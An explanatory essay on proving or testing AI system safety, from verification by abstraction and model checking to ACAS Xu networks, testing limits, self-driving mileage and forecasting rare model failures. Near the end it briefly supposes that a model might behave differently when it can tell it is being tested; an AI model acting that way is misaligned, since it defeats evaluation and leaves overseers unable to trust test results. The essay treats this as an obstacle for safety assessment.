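# Can abstraction support safety conclusions about AI systems whose behaviours are too many to check?

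## What it means to analyse a system's behaviour

Analysing a system's behaviour means working out what the system will do, including in situations it has not yet faced. Engineers do this for aircraft controls, medical devices and railway signals before they let anyone depend on them. They can test the system by running it and watching what it does, or they can reason from how it works to what it must do. The strictest form of such reasoning is mathematical proof. Researchers have been trying to apply both methods to artificial intelligence, especially to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition, driverless cars and chatbots. This is difficult because a chatbot accepts any text and a driverless car may drive down any street on any day, so nobody can list everything either might do, let alone check it.

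### The argument in steps

The doubt about whether anyone can know such a system to be safe comes down to a short argument:

1. To call a system safe is to make a claim about all the behaviours it could show under the conditions of its use, including those nobody has seen.
2. Nobody can examine all those behaviours one at a time, because there are far too many.
3. The claim must therefore rest on something that reaches past the examined cases: an abstraction (a simpler description that stands in for many cases at once) or generalisation (an inference from the cases someone tested to the cases nobody did).
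4. Both can fail. An abstraction can leave out the very behaviour that does the harm, or be so coarse that nothing useful follows from it. Untested cases can differ from tested ones in the one respect that matters.

The opening premise also applies to safety claims that aren't absolute, and few real ones are. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call an automatic emergency brake safe if it prevents accidents in prescribed situations, "at least up to some tolerable quantity". A claim that the accident rate is tolerable still covers the whole set of behaviours, with each one weighted by how often it occurs, so a tester who has seen a small part of the set has to infer the rest.

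Abstractions can fail, but that does not mean a given one does, and people routinely rely on abstractions that cover infinitely many cases. For example, nobody tries every pair of numbers before trusting that a + b equals b + a. A short proof covers them all because the pairs share a structure that the proof can use. So having too many cases to examine does not by itself make them impossible to know about. A learned system might be hard to analyse because it has so many behaviours, or because those behaviours lack any pattern an analyst can exploit. Faster computers would help somewhat with the first problem but much less with the second.

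### The terms, on a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute, switches the heater on if the room is below 19 degrees, switches it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. A *behaviour* is what a system does on one input or, if the system acts over time, over one whole sequence of inputs and actions. For the thermostat, a behaviour is a complete history of readings and switchings from, say, October to April. The *behaviour space* is the set of all such histories, for every starting temperature and every kind of weather. The *specification* states precisely what counts as acceptable, for instance "a room that starts at 20 degrees stays between 18 and 22".

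*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) say the procedure needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The result is a yes or a no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. For the thermostat, the model of the system is the switching rule, and the model of the environment is a room that never cools while the heater is on, never warms while it is off, and never changes by more than half a degree in a minute.

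The proof goes like this. Take any reading between 18.5 and 21.5. If it is below 19, the heater goes on and the next reading lies between 18.5 and 19.5. If it is above 21, the heater goes off and the next reading lies between 20.5 and 21.5. If it is anywhere from 19 to 21, the heater may be on or off, but half a degree can take the room no further than 18.5 or 21.5. In every case the next reading is back in the range, and so is the one after that, for ever. A room that starts at 20 therefore meets the specification, and three cases have dealt with infinitely many histories. (Rueß and Burton put the emergency brake's safety in the same form, EB(S) ⊆ S: from any state in the set S of known safe states, the braking system leads only to states that are also in S.)

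A method is *sound* if it never proves something false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind as true or false. The thermostat method is sound as long as the assumptions about the room are true, but it is not complete. Suppose the real room never changes by more than a fifth of a degree in a minute and always stays between 18.6 and 21.4 degrees. The method can't prove that the room stays in this range, because the half-degree assumption allows a reading of 18.5. It instead reports a possible violation that can never happen, which engineers call a false alarm.

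For programs in general there is no way round this choice. No automatic tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because the correctness of programs is undecidable: no procedure settles it in every case. As Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, explains, the designer of a tool has to let it run on without an answer, miss errors or raise false alarms on some programs. (A network that computes its answer in a fixed number of simple steps can escape this result, and complete methods for such networks do exist.)

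### Three kinds of abstraction

People use "abstraction" to mean at least three different things, and much confusion about AI safety comes from using one of them to support conclusions that require another.

An *over-approximation* is an abstraction that includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. The thermostat proof used one. Its assumptions allow a room to stay at exactly 19.7 degrees all night with the heater off and then lose half a degree in a single minute, which no real room does. If every behaviour in the abstraction meets the specification, so does every real one, and the analyst can conclude that the system is safe. If the proof fails, the analyst cannot yet conclude anything, because the behaviour that broke the specification may be one that cannot occur. Seshia and colleagues expect this problem with driverless cars in rush-hour traffic. An environment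 model loose enough to include everything other road users might do is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

A *simplified model believed to be accurate*, by contrast, can leave out some of the system's real behaviours. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, a study of systems that mix sudden switching with continuous change, models a thermostat by an equation in which the temperature x falls at a rate of 0.1x while the heater is off. If time is in hours and temperature in degrees Celsius, a room at 21 degrees cools to 19 in one hour. But under this equation the temperature heads towards zero, so it describes a night when it is zero outside. At ten below, the same room would cool that far in about forty minutes. The model replaces many real behaviours with one, so it misses cases like this. A proof about the model holds for the model, but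 applying it to the room takes separate evidence, such as measurements, that the two agree closely enough for the purpose. Cousot makes the same point about verification on finite models, which may be sound on the model but unsound on the system.

An analyst cannot tell from the mathematics alone which of these two they have. The half-degree assumption gives an over-approximation only if it is true of the room, and if someone leaves a window open in January, the room may well cool with the heater on. An analyst can derive an over-approximation of a program or a neural network from the code or the numbers inside it, but for a room or a street, someone has to check the assumptions by observation.

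Some claims about a system are *general descriptions drawn from observed cases*. Examples are "This thermostat keeps the house comfortable", said after a month of living with it, and "This model is honest", said after some thousands of conversations with a chatbot. Nobody derived either claim from the mechanism, and neither is guaranteed to cover every behaviour. Such a description gives reason to expect that similar cases will probably go the same way, but it doesn't specify how probable that is or which cases count as similar. A month of comfort in May, for example, is poor evidence about January. These descriptions are still useful, and most of what people know about one another takes this form, but their grammar is misleading. "Is honest" sounds like a fact about the mechanism, like "never exceeds 21.5 degrees", when the evidence for it is a record of conversations that happened to go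 well.

### From testing to proof

Computer scientists had worked through most of this before neural networks mattered to anyone outside research. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that all of them still had to be correct. He reasoned that nobody knows in advance which few will come up, and that programmers want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers, which they can do only if every product is correct.

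Dijkstra wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, this is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying every one. Dijkstra knew this, since the multiplier's inputs are finite too. His point was that anything of interest has too many inputs to try, and that a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases.

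Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the machine rather than treat it as a black box. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes how someone who studies the inside of a mechanism can conclude from a few working cases that "all others must work as well". It advises that if such reasoning depends on structure, programmers should restrict themselves to programs whose structure supports it. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called abstraction the only mental tool by which a finite piece of reasoning can cover a myriad of cases, and added that its purpose is "not to be vague" but to create a level at which "one can be absolutely precise". By that standard, "this model is honest" is not an abstraction until someone defines "honest".

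Such proofs depend on their assumptions. A proof that assumes perfect arithmetic guarantees nothing on a machine that rounds its numbers, so the programmer has to state which properties of arithmetic the proof needs. Dijkstra admitted that he and his colleagues had blundered when implementing the programming language ALGOL 60 by counting two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Under that rule, a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed a = c, and the comparison turned out to be almost useless.

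In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general mathematical theory of this kind of approximation. The analysis runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, if x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15. The theory sets out when a conclusion drawn from the descriptions must also be true of the program. According to Cousot, industry has used tools of this kind that raise very few or no false alarms, though for specific families of programs and properties.

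Model checking developed in the following decade. Early model checkers listed every state that a finite model of a system could reach and checked the property in each one. They soon ran into the *state explosion problem*, in which the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components that run side by side. Ten components with ten states each already have ten billion combinations. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, reported that methods which listed states one by one had reached a limit of about 10⁸ states. Their own method handled models with more than 10²⁰ by using logical formulas to describe whole sets of states. They stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that branches on one yes-or-no variable at a time and stores identical branches only once.

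A small example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no variables in ten pairs, and we want to know whether both members of any pair are true. A table of all the cases has over a million rows. A diagram that tests the variables pair by pair needs only twenty branching points. A diagram that tests the first member of every pair before any second member needs about two thousand, because it has to distinguish every combination of the first ten values. All three represent the same function over the same cases. Burch and colleagues attribute their success to this sort of regularity. They say that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which makes the state space much less complicated than its size suggests, but that the diagrams do not prevent an explosion in every case. Digital circuits are regular because engineers build them out of repeated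 parts.

### Why a neural network is different

A neural network is, in effect, a very large arithmetic formula. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score for each possible label. A language model receives text converted to numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program sets the weights. It starts with random ones, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the one the developers wanted, nudges every weight in the direction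 that shrinks the error, and repeats this a huge number of times.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers of critical systems start from the system's purpose. They first write requirements (what the system must bring about in the world), then specifications, and then the parts themselves. They check the specifications against the requirements and the parts against the specifications, and they check that anything which came from no requirement does no harm. Little in a trained network can be checked this way, because its millions or billions of weights came out of training and nobody wrote down what any particular unit was for. Engineers can check the code that runs the network in the ordinary way, but this shows only that it multiplies and adds correctly. Even the network as a whole may lack a specification. Seshia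 and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a component that has to tell humans from other objects, and offer no ready answer. Rueß and Burton describe how developers in practice rely on the training examples in place of a specification, but each example settles the right answer only for itself. For all other inputs, developers rely on what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "hope" that a system which works correctly on the training examples will work correctly on all similar ones.

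## How many behaviours there are, and when all can be checked

The number of behaviours is easy to calculate for a system that takes one input at a time. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. According to the documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can read up to 1,024 at once. There are therefore 50,257²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens. The numbers are also very large for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a desktop icon, consists of 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷² such pictures, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

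Faster computers make it possible to check every case in some very large sets. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would get through every case of Dijkstra's multiplier in seven months, and a thousand such processors would take about five hours. There are far too many prompts for this to work. A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ of the 10⁹⁴. Each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 50,257, so a computer fifty thousand times faster could check all prompts only about one token longer in the same time.

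Most of those prompts are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but leaving them out helps less than one might hope. Suppose that only ten tokens could sensibly come next at any point in a text. There would still be 10²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens and 10¹⁰²⁴ that fill the window. (And someone who wants the model to misbehave is free to type gibberish.)

A system that acts over time has even more behaviours. For example, an agent may send a command to a computer, read what comes back and then choose its next command. If each command can have ten results, a task of 100 commands can go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, even if the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. If it chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, there are more. The agent's actions also change what it sees next. Once it has deleted a file, it can't read that file later. So a tester can't simply list the inputs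 beforehand. A list collected by watching one agent may lack the situations that a different agent, or a later version of the same one, would bring about.

### A table for avoiding collisions

Engineers have nonetheless dealt with sets of this size, for example in aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which uses hand-written rules to decide when to tell the pilots to climb or descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its intended successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table computed in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a standard for the aeroplane version in 2020, but it had not yet certified a commercial product when the aviation news outlet The Air Current reported on the system in 2026. After an airliner and an army helicopter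 collided near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

To make the table, the engineers divide the possible situations into as many as ten million states, each combining the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. They assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to alerting the pilots, and they estimate how likely each next state is after each piece of advice. The computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, where the penalties are known. For every state one step earlier, it averages the penalties of the states that might follow each piece of advice, weighted by their probabilities, and records the advice with the lowest penalty, along with that penalty. It repeats this step by step back to the start.

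This method is called *dynamic programming*. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, yet the whole calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It can be so quick because, in the model, what happens next depends only on the present state and the advice, and not on how the aircraft got there. All the trajectories that pass through a state can share one calculation. With ten states at each of forty steps, for example, there can be 10⁴⁰ trajectories, but there are only 400 states to work through. (The result is the best advice *for the model*. Whether real pilots and aircraft behave like the model is a matter for observation, as it was with the thermostat's cooling equation.)

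The tables can get large. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also gives five kinds of horizontal advice: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe a table for it in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The table had seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It had 120 million grid points with five scores at each, and took up over 2 gigabytes. They estimated that it would have to be under 120 megabytes for older certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

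A network trained this way only approximates the table, and its average accuracy may not show where it goes wrong. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used early networks with full ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of states where the table called for a turn. These tables have about 450 million states between them, so they are not the table that Julian and colleagues compressed, and that difference may explain some of the disagreement. The pattern is still worrying, because the networks did worst in the situations the system exists for.

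### Checking every point

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, dealt with such errors by finding all of them. They worked with two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. After training the networks, they ran each one on every point of its grid and compared its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differed, they stored the right answer in a separate table of corrections. In use, the system rounds its readings to the nearest grid point, then uses the correction for that point if there is one and the network's advice otherwise. They call the combination of network and corrections a Safety Net.

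| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in all | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

(A MiB, or mebibyte, is slightly more than a million bytes.) At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a desktop processor, running every point once would take about half an hour. After that, nobody has to infer anything about the grid points from a sample. The combined system gives the table's answer at every grid point, however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list of corrections longer.

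Developers normally test a network on examples kept out of its training, because a network that has only memorised its training examples may fail on new ones. Christensen and colleagues instead trained and tested their network on every point in the grid. They wanted it to memorise, and there were no new examples on the grid for it to fail on. The European aviation regulator asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network may do on inputs outside its training. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful, but on this grid the shortfall is exactly zero because training left no points out.

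Christensen and colleagues measure their storage savings against a table they did not compress. They compare their totals, 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one, with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one. A plain list with one byte of advice for each of their own grid points would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. They estimate that a tighter encoding of the corrections would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, somewhat less than the plain list. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that exhaustive checking works than that networks save space at this scale.

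The guarantee is also limited to the grid points. In the horizontal system, neighbouring points lie nine degrees apart in bearing and, at long range, up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. A real aircraft will nearly always be between points. The system then gives the advice for the nearest point, and the check does not establish that this advice is right for the aircraft's actual position.

Moreover, "right" here only means "the same as the table". Boniol and colleagues tested full ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that other researchers had proposed as sensible requirements, and four failed in at least one table. Solvers had earlier proved some of these same properties for some of the networks. When a property fails, it is not obvious whether the table or the property is at fault. Even perfect advice at each moment does not guarantee that two aircraft following it will stay apart. Bak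 and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that keeping aircraft apart is the purpose of the system, but most of the verification work had not examined whether it does so.

The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the official standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792, over twenty thousand times as many. For the vertical system, the increase is about thirtyfold.

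Checking that many points is still feasible. If each point took as long as it does now, checking forty networks at 1.2 billion points each would take one processor about eleven days. Storing the corrections would be harder. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35 percent of points, there would be some 170 million corrections. Even at the 13 bytes each that Christensen and colleagues propose for the horizontal system, these would fill about 2 gigabytes, as much as the table that Julian and colleagues set out to shrink. The error rate might be higher or lower on the larger problem.

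### Size and structure

Boniol and colleagues avoided the approximation by storing the full ACAS Xu tables as binary decision diagrams, the branching structures that Burch and colleagues used in 1992 to represent huge sets of states. Each table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes with all its scores. The diagrams keep only the advice, which would take 90 megabytes at one byte per state. They store it in 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes without changing any of it.

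They could do this because the advice comes in large blocks. If the advice is a strong left turn in one situation, it is usually the same in neighbouring ones, and the diagram can store what they have in common once. To increase this sharing, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one binary digit. A program then changed the order in which one diagram tested its variables, which cut it from about 902,000 branching points to 484,000. These methods would not have worked on a table with the same number of states but random advice. By information theory, such a table takes at least 26 megabytes on average, however it is encoded.

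The same regularity lets an analyst check all the states at once. For example, Boniol and colleagues wrote their own requirement that the system should advise "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft comes up from behind within a certain range of distances and angles. They built a diagram for the states that fit this description, combined it with the diagram for states where the system advises something else, and checked whether any state was in both. They found none in any of the five tables. If there had been one, the method would have produced it as a counterexample.

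This kind of regularity can let us establish something about all of an AI system's behaviours even when there are too many to check one at a time. The popular argument that nobody could ever know an AI system to be safe leaves out this possibility. Take the linear function 3x − 2y + 1, where x and y can each be any number from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many pairs, but two short sums bound the function's value for all of them. Since 3x is never more than 3 and −2y is never more than 0, the value is never more than 4, which it reaches when x is 1 and y is 0. By the same reasoning, it is never less than −1.

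Now take the 10⁷³⁹⁸ small colour pictures, and suppose a very simple classifier gives each a score by multiplying every brightness value by a weight and adding up the results:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

A picture gets the highest possible score when each brightness value is 255 where its weight is positive and 0 where its weight is negative. That score is b plus 255 times the sum of the positive weights. If it is below the threshold for raising an alarm, no picture can raise one, and proving this takes at most 3,072 additions and a multiplication. The same calculation would work if brightness values could be fractions and there were infinitely many pictures. It is just as easy to limit what small changes to a picture can do. If no brightness value changes by more than 2, the score cannot change by more than twice the sum of the weights' absolute values.

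Suppose instead that someone had assigned "alarm" or "no alarm" to each of those pictures by tossing a coin. An analyst who had checked every picture but one would know nothing about the last. The inputs and the question are the same as before, but now no argument covers more than one case at a time. A computer could still check all 53,792 points of a small grid in about a second, with or without a pattern, but it could not check 10⁷³⁹⁸ pictures one by one.

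A neural network made of ReLUs is somewhere between the two. It is piecewise linear, because each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Reasoning like that above works on each piece, but there can be a great many pieces. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, this can be enough structure. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net whose developers fixed both aircraft's speeds and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes, each containing infinitely many states. For each box, the developers used verification tools to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table's throughout. A successful proof also covered the states between the grid points. The developers stored the table's answers wherever a proof failed.

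## What a finite number of tests can show

When there are too many cases to check and no proof covers them all, developers test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. A short calculation shows how strongly a sample with no failures supports those conclusions.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use, and a tester picks n of those cases at random. The system passes each one with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this probability is about e⁻³, or just under 5 percent, and if p is larger, it is lower. Statisticians therefore say that if a system passes all n tests, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

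(This does not mean that a system which passes has a 95 percent chance of being that good. If nearly all the systems that come in for testing are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.)

The number of possible inputs appears nowhere in this calculation. Three thousand clean tests put the failure rate below one in a thousand whether the system has a million possible inputs or 10⁴⁸¹⁴, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. Sampling therefore copes perfectly well with the size of the behaviour space. It has trouble with rare failures:

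| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If a system is used a billion times a day, a developer who has run three million tests without a failure still can't exclude nearly a thousand failures a day. At ten seconds per test, one copy of the system would take about a year to run three million tests and 950 years to run three billion. A thousand copies could run the three billion in about a year, but someone or something would also have to judge three billion answers. To exclude a rate of one failure a year, the developer would need more than a trillion tests without a failure.

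### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem for flight software whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies side by side would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

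Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try to predict a program's eventual reliability from how quickly it improved as programmers fixed bugs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 percent after they removed six. Extended far beyond the data, this trend implied that the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs were removed. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

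Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows so much because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so removing each one improves the program less. The paper cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one.

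Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, but the versions' failures are not independent. If they were, and each version failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. A tester could then measure each version's failure rate with a feasible number of tests and calculate the combined rate. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version has failed on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

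Testing for independence brings back the original difficulty. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli note that a tester could run the system for a century, see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. The tester's reliability estimate would then be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe after a clean test. They show that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

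t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that a system will double its failure-free running time is therefore 50 percent. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially start the test already believing that the system will run that long without failure.

Tests can sometimes give good grounds for confidence about untested cases. If a bridge stands under a load far heavier than traffic will put on it, its builders can be confident that it will hold lighter loads. One test covers many cases because the bridge's response varies smoothly with load. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually lacks this continuity. Its failures come from particular combinations of events, and there is often no quantity like weight that a tester can increase.

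For conventional software, engineers can get their prior confidence from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation in which engineers are 95 percent sure, before testing, that a system has no dangerous faults. After n hours without failure, they can expect about 10n more, whereas an observer with no prior knowledge could give only even odds on another n. Engineers also don't need to justify a fleet's whole lifetime at once. If the few aircraft flying in the first year need 100,000 safe hours between them, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and the first year's flying then becomes evidence for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with machine learning, because nobody understands how they work well enough to have that prior confidence.

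According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines of the time prescribed good practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show that a program met such a limit. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, safety-critical software was assumed to fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. 30,000 tests without a failure can support that rate, and the plant needs other protection for the times when the software fails.

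### How many miles make a car safe

In 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. If nobody died along the way, they would have to drive 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

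That is the best case. If people do die, the tester has to estimate a rate from a handful of deaths, which takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock gave these distances, all for 95 percent confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
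| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more driving to detect. For cars only 5 percent better than human drivers, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

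Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven about the best-case distance while carrying passengers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance might shift a count of 185 by about 15 percent either way, which is far too little to explain the gap.

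At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. So the same miles are strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. If the cars avoid injuries because they brake earlier and are never driven drunk, they will probably avoid deaths for the same reasons, but that conclusion rests on an argument about how accidents happen, not on the count.

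The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Waymo's figures imply that people would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 0.77 per million, but it counts reported injuries rather than crashes and covers every kind of road. A December 2025 message to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists mismatched baselines among the common faults in such studies. For example, some compare driving in easy conditions with averages that include hard ones.

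TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out one city as an exception. The average crash rate over several cities can be low even if the rate in one of them is high, so the average gives little assurance about safety in that city.

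### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use, the system stays the same, and the tester recognises a failure when it happens. All three conditions are hard to meet with self-driving cars.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that several had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Many millions of miles on ordinary streets are weak evidence about such situations because they include so few of them, and roads also change after the test is over. If freeway work zones made up one mile in 100,000 of the test, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 miles of work zones, and the bound for work zones would rest on those miles alone.

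Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so someone counting only crashes would record them as successful driving. People grading a chatbot's answers likewise record a success when they overlook a mistake in plausible code. If graders catch only half of all failures, a clean record over n tests puts the failure rate below 6/n rather than 3/n. If they never catch some kind of failure, no number of tests can put an upper limit on how often it happens.

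Software updates cause a different problem. The 270 million miles were driven by a succession of versions, and strictly speaking only the current version's miles count as tests of it. If a fleet covers ten million miles between updates, those miles alone can only show that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Engineers naturally assume that the new version is much like the old one and carry most of the evidence over. This is often reasonable, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can measure the similarity between two programs in a way that determines how much evidence to carry over. The same problem arises each time a developer retrains a language model.

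Some users of language models also look for failures on purpose, and a random sample of last month's prompts will not represent the prompts of someone who spends a week trying to break the model. A model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, in which case the tests do not sample its behaviour in use.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Each test in the 3/n calculation records only a pass or a fail. Researchers can get more information from a language model, because it computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Two failures that never occur in a million tests may have very different probabilities, and researchers have ways to estimate them.

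Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call each prompt's probability of producing a given bad behaviour its elicitation probability. If a prompt leads to a dangerous answer one time in 10,000, a single test of it will almost certainly miss the danger. So they estimate the elicitation probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest ones to the highest that a much larger set of prompts would contain.

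Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 10 has at least a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of eliciting a bad answer, one in 100 has at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Each time the prompts get ten times rarer, the exponent halves. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 reaches 10⁻², and one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. Without having seen a bad answer, the developer can then forecast that 100,000 user prompts will include one that produces a bad answer about a tenth of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern has the form that Jones and colleagues use. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. Statistical theory about extreme values, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood, gives some reason to expect a straight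 line among the highest scores.

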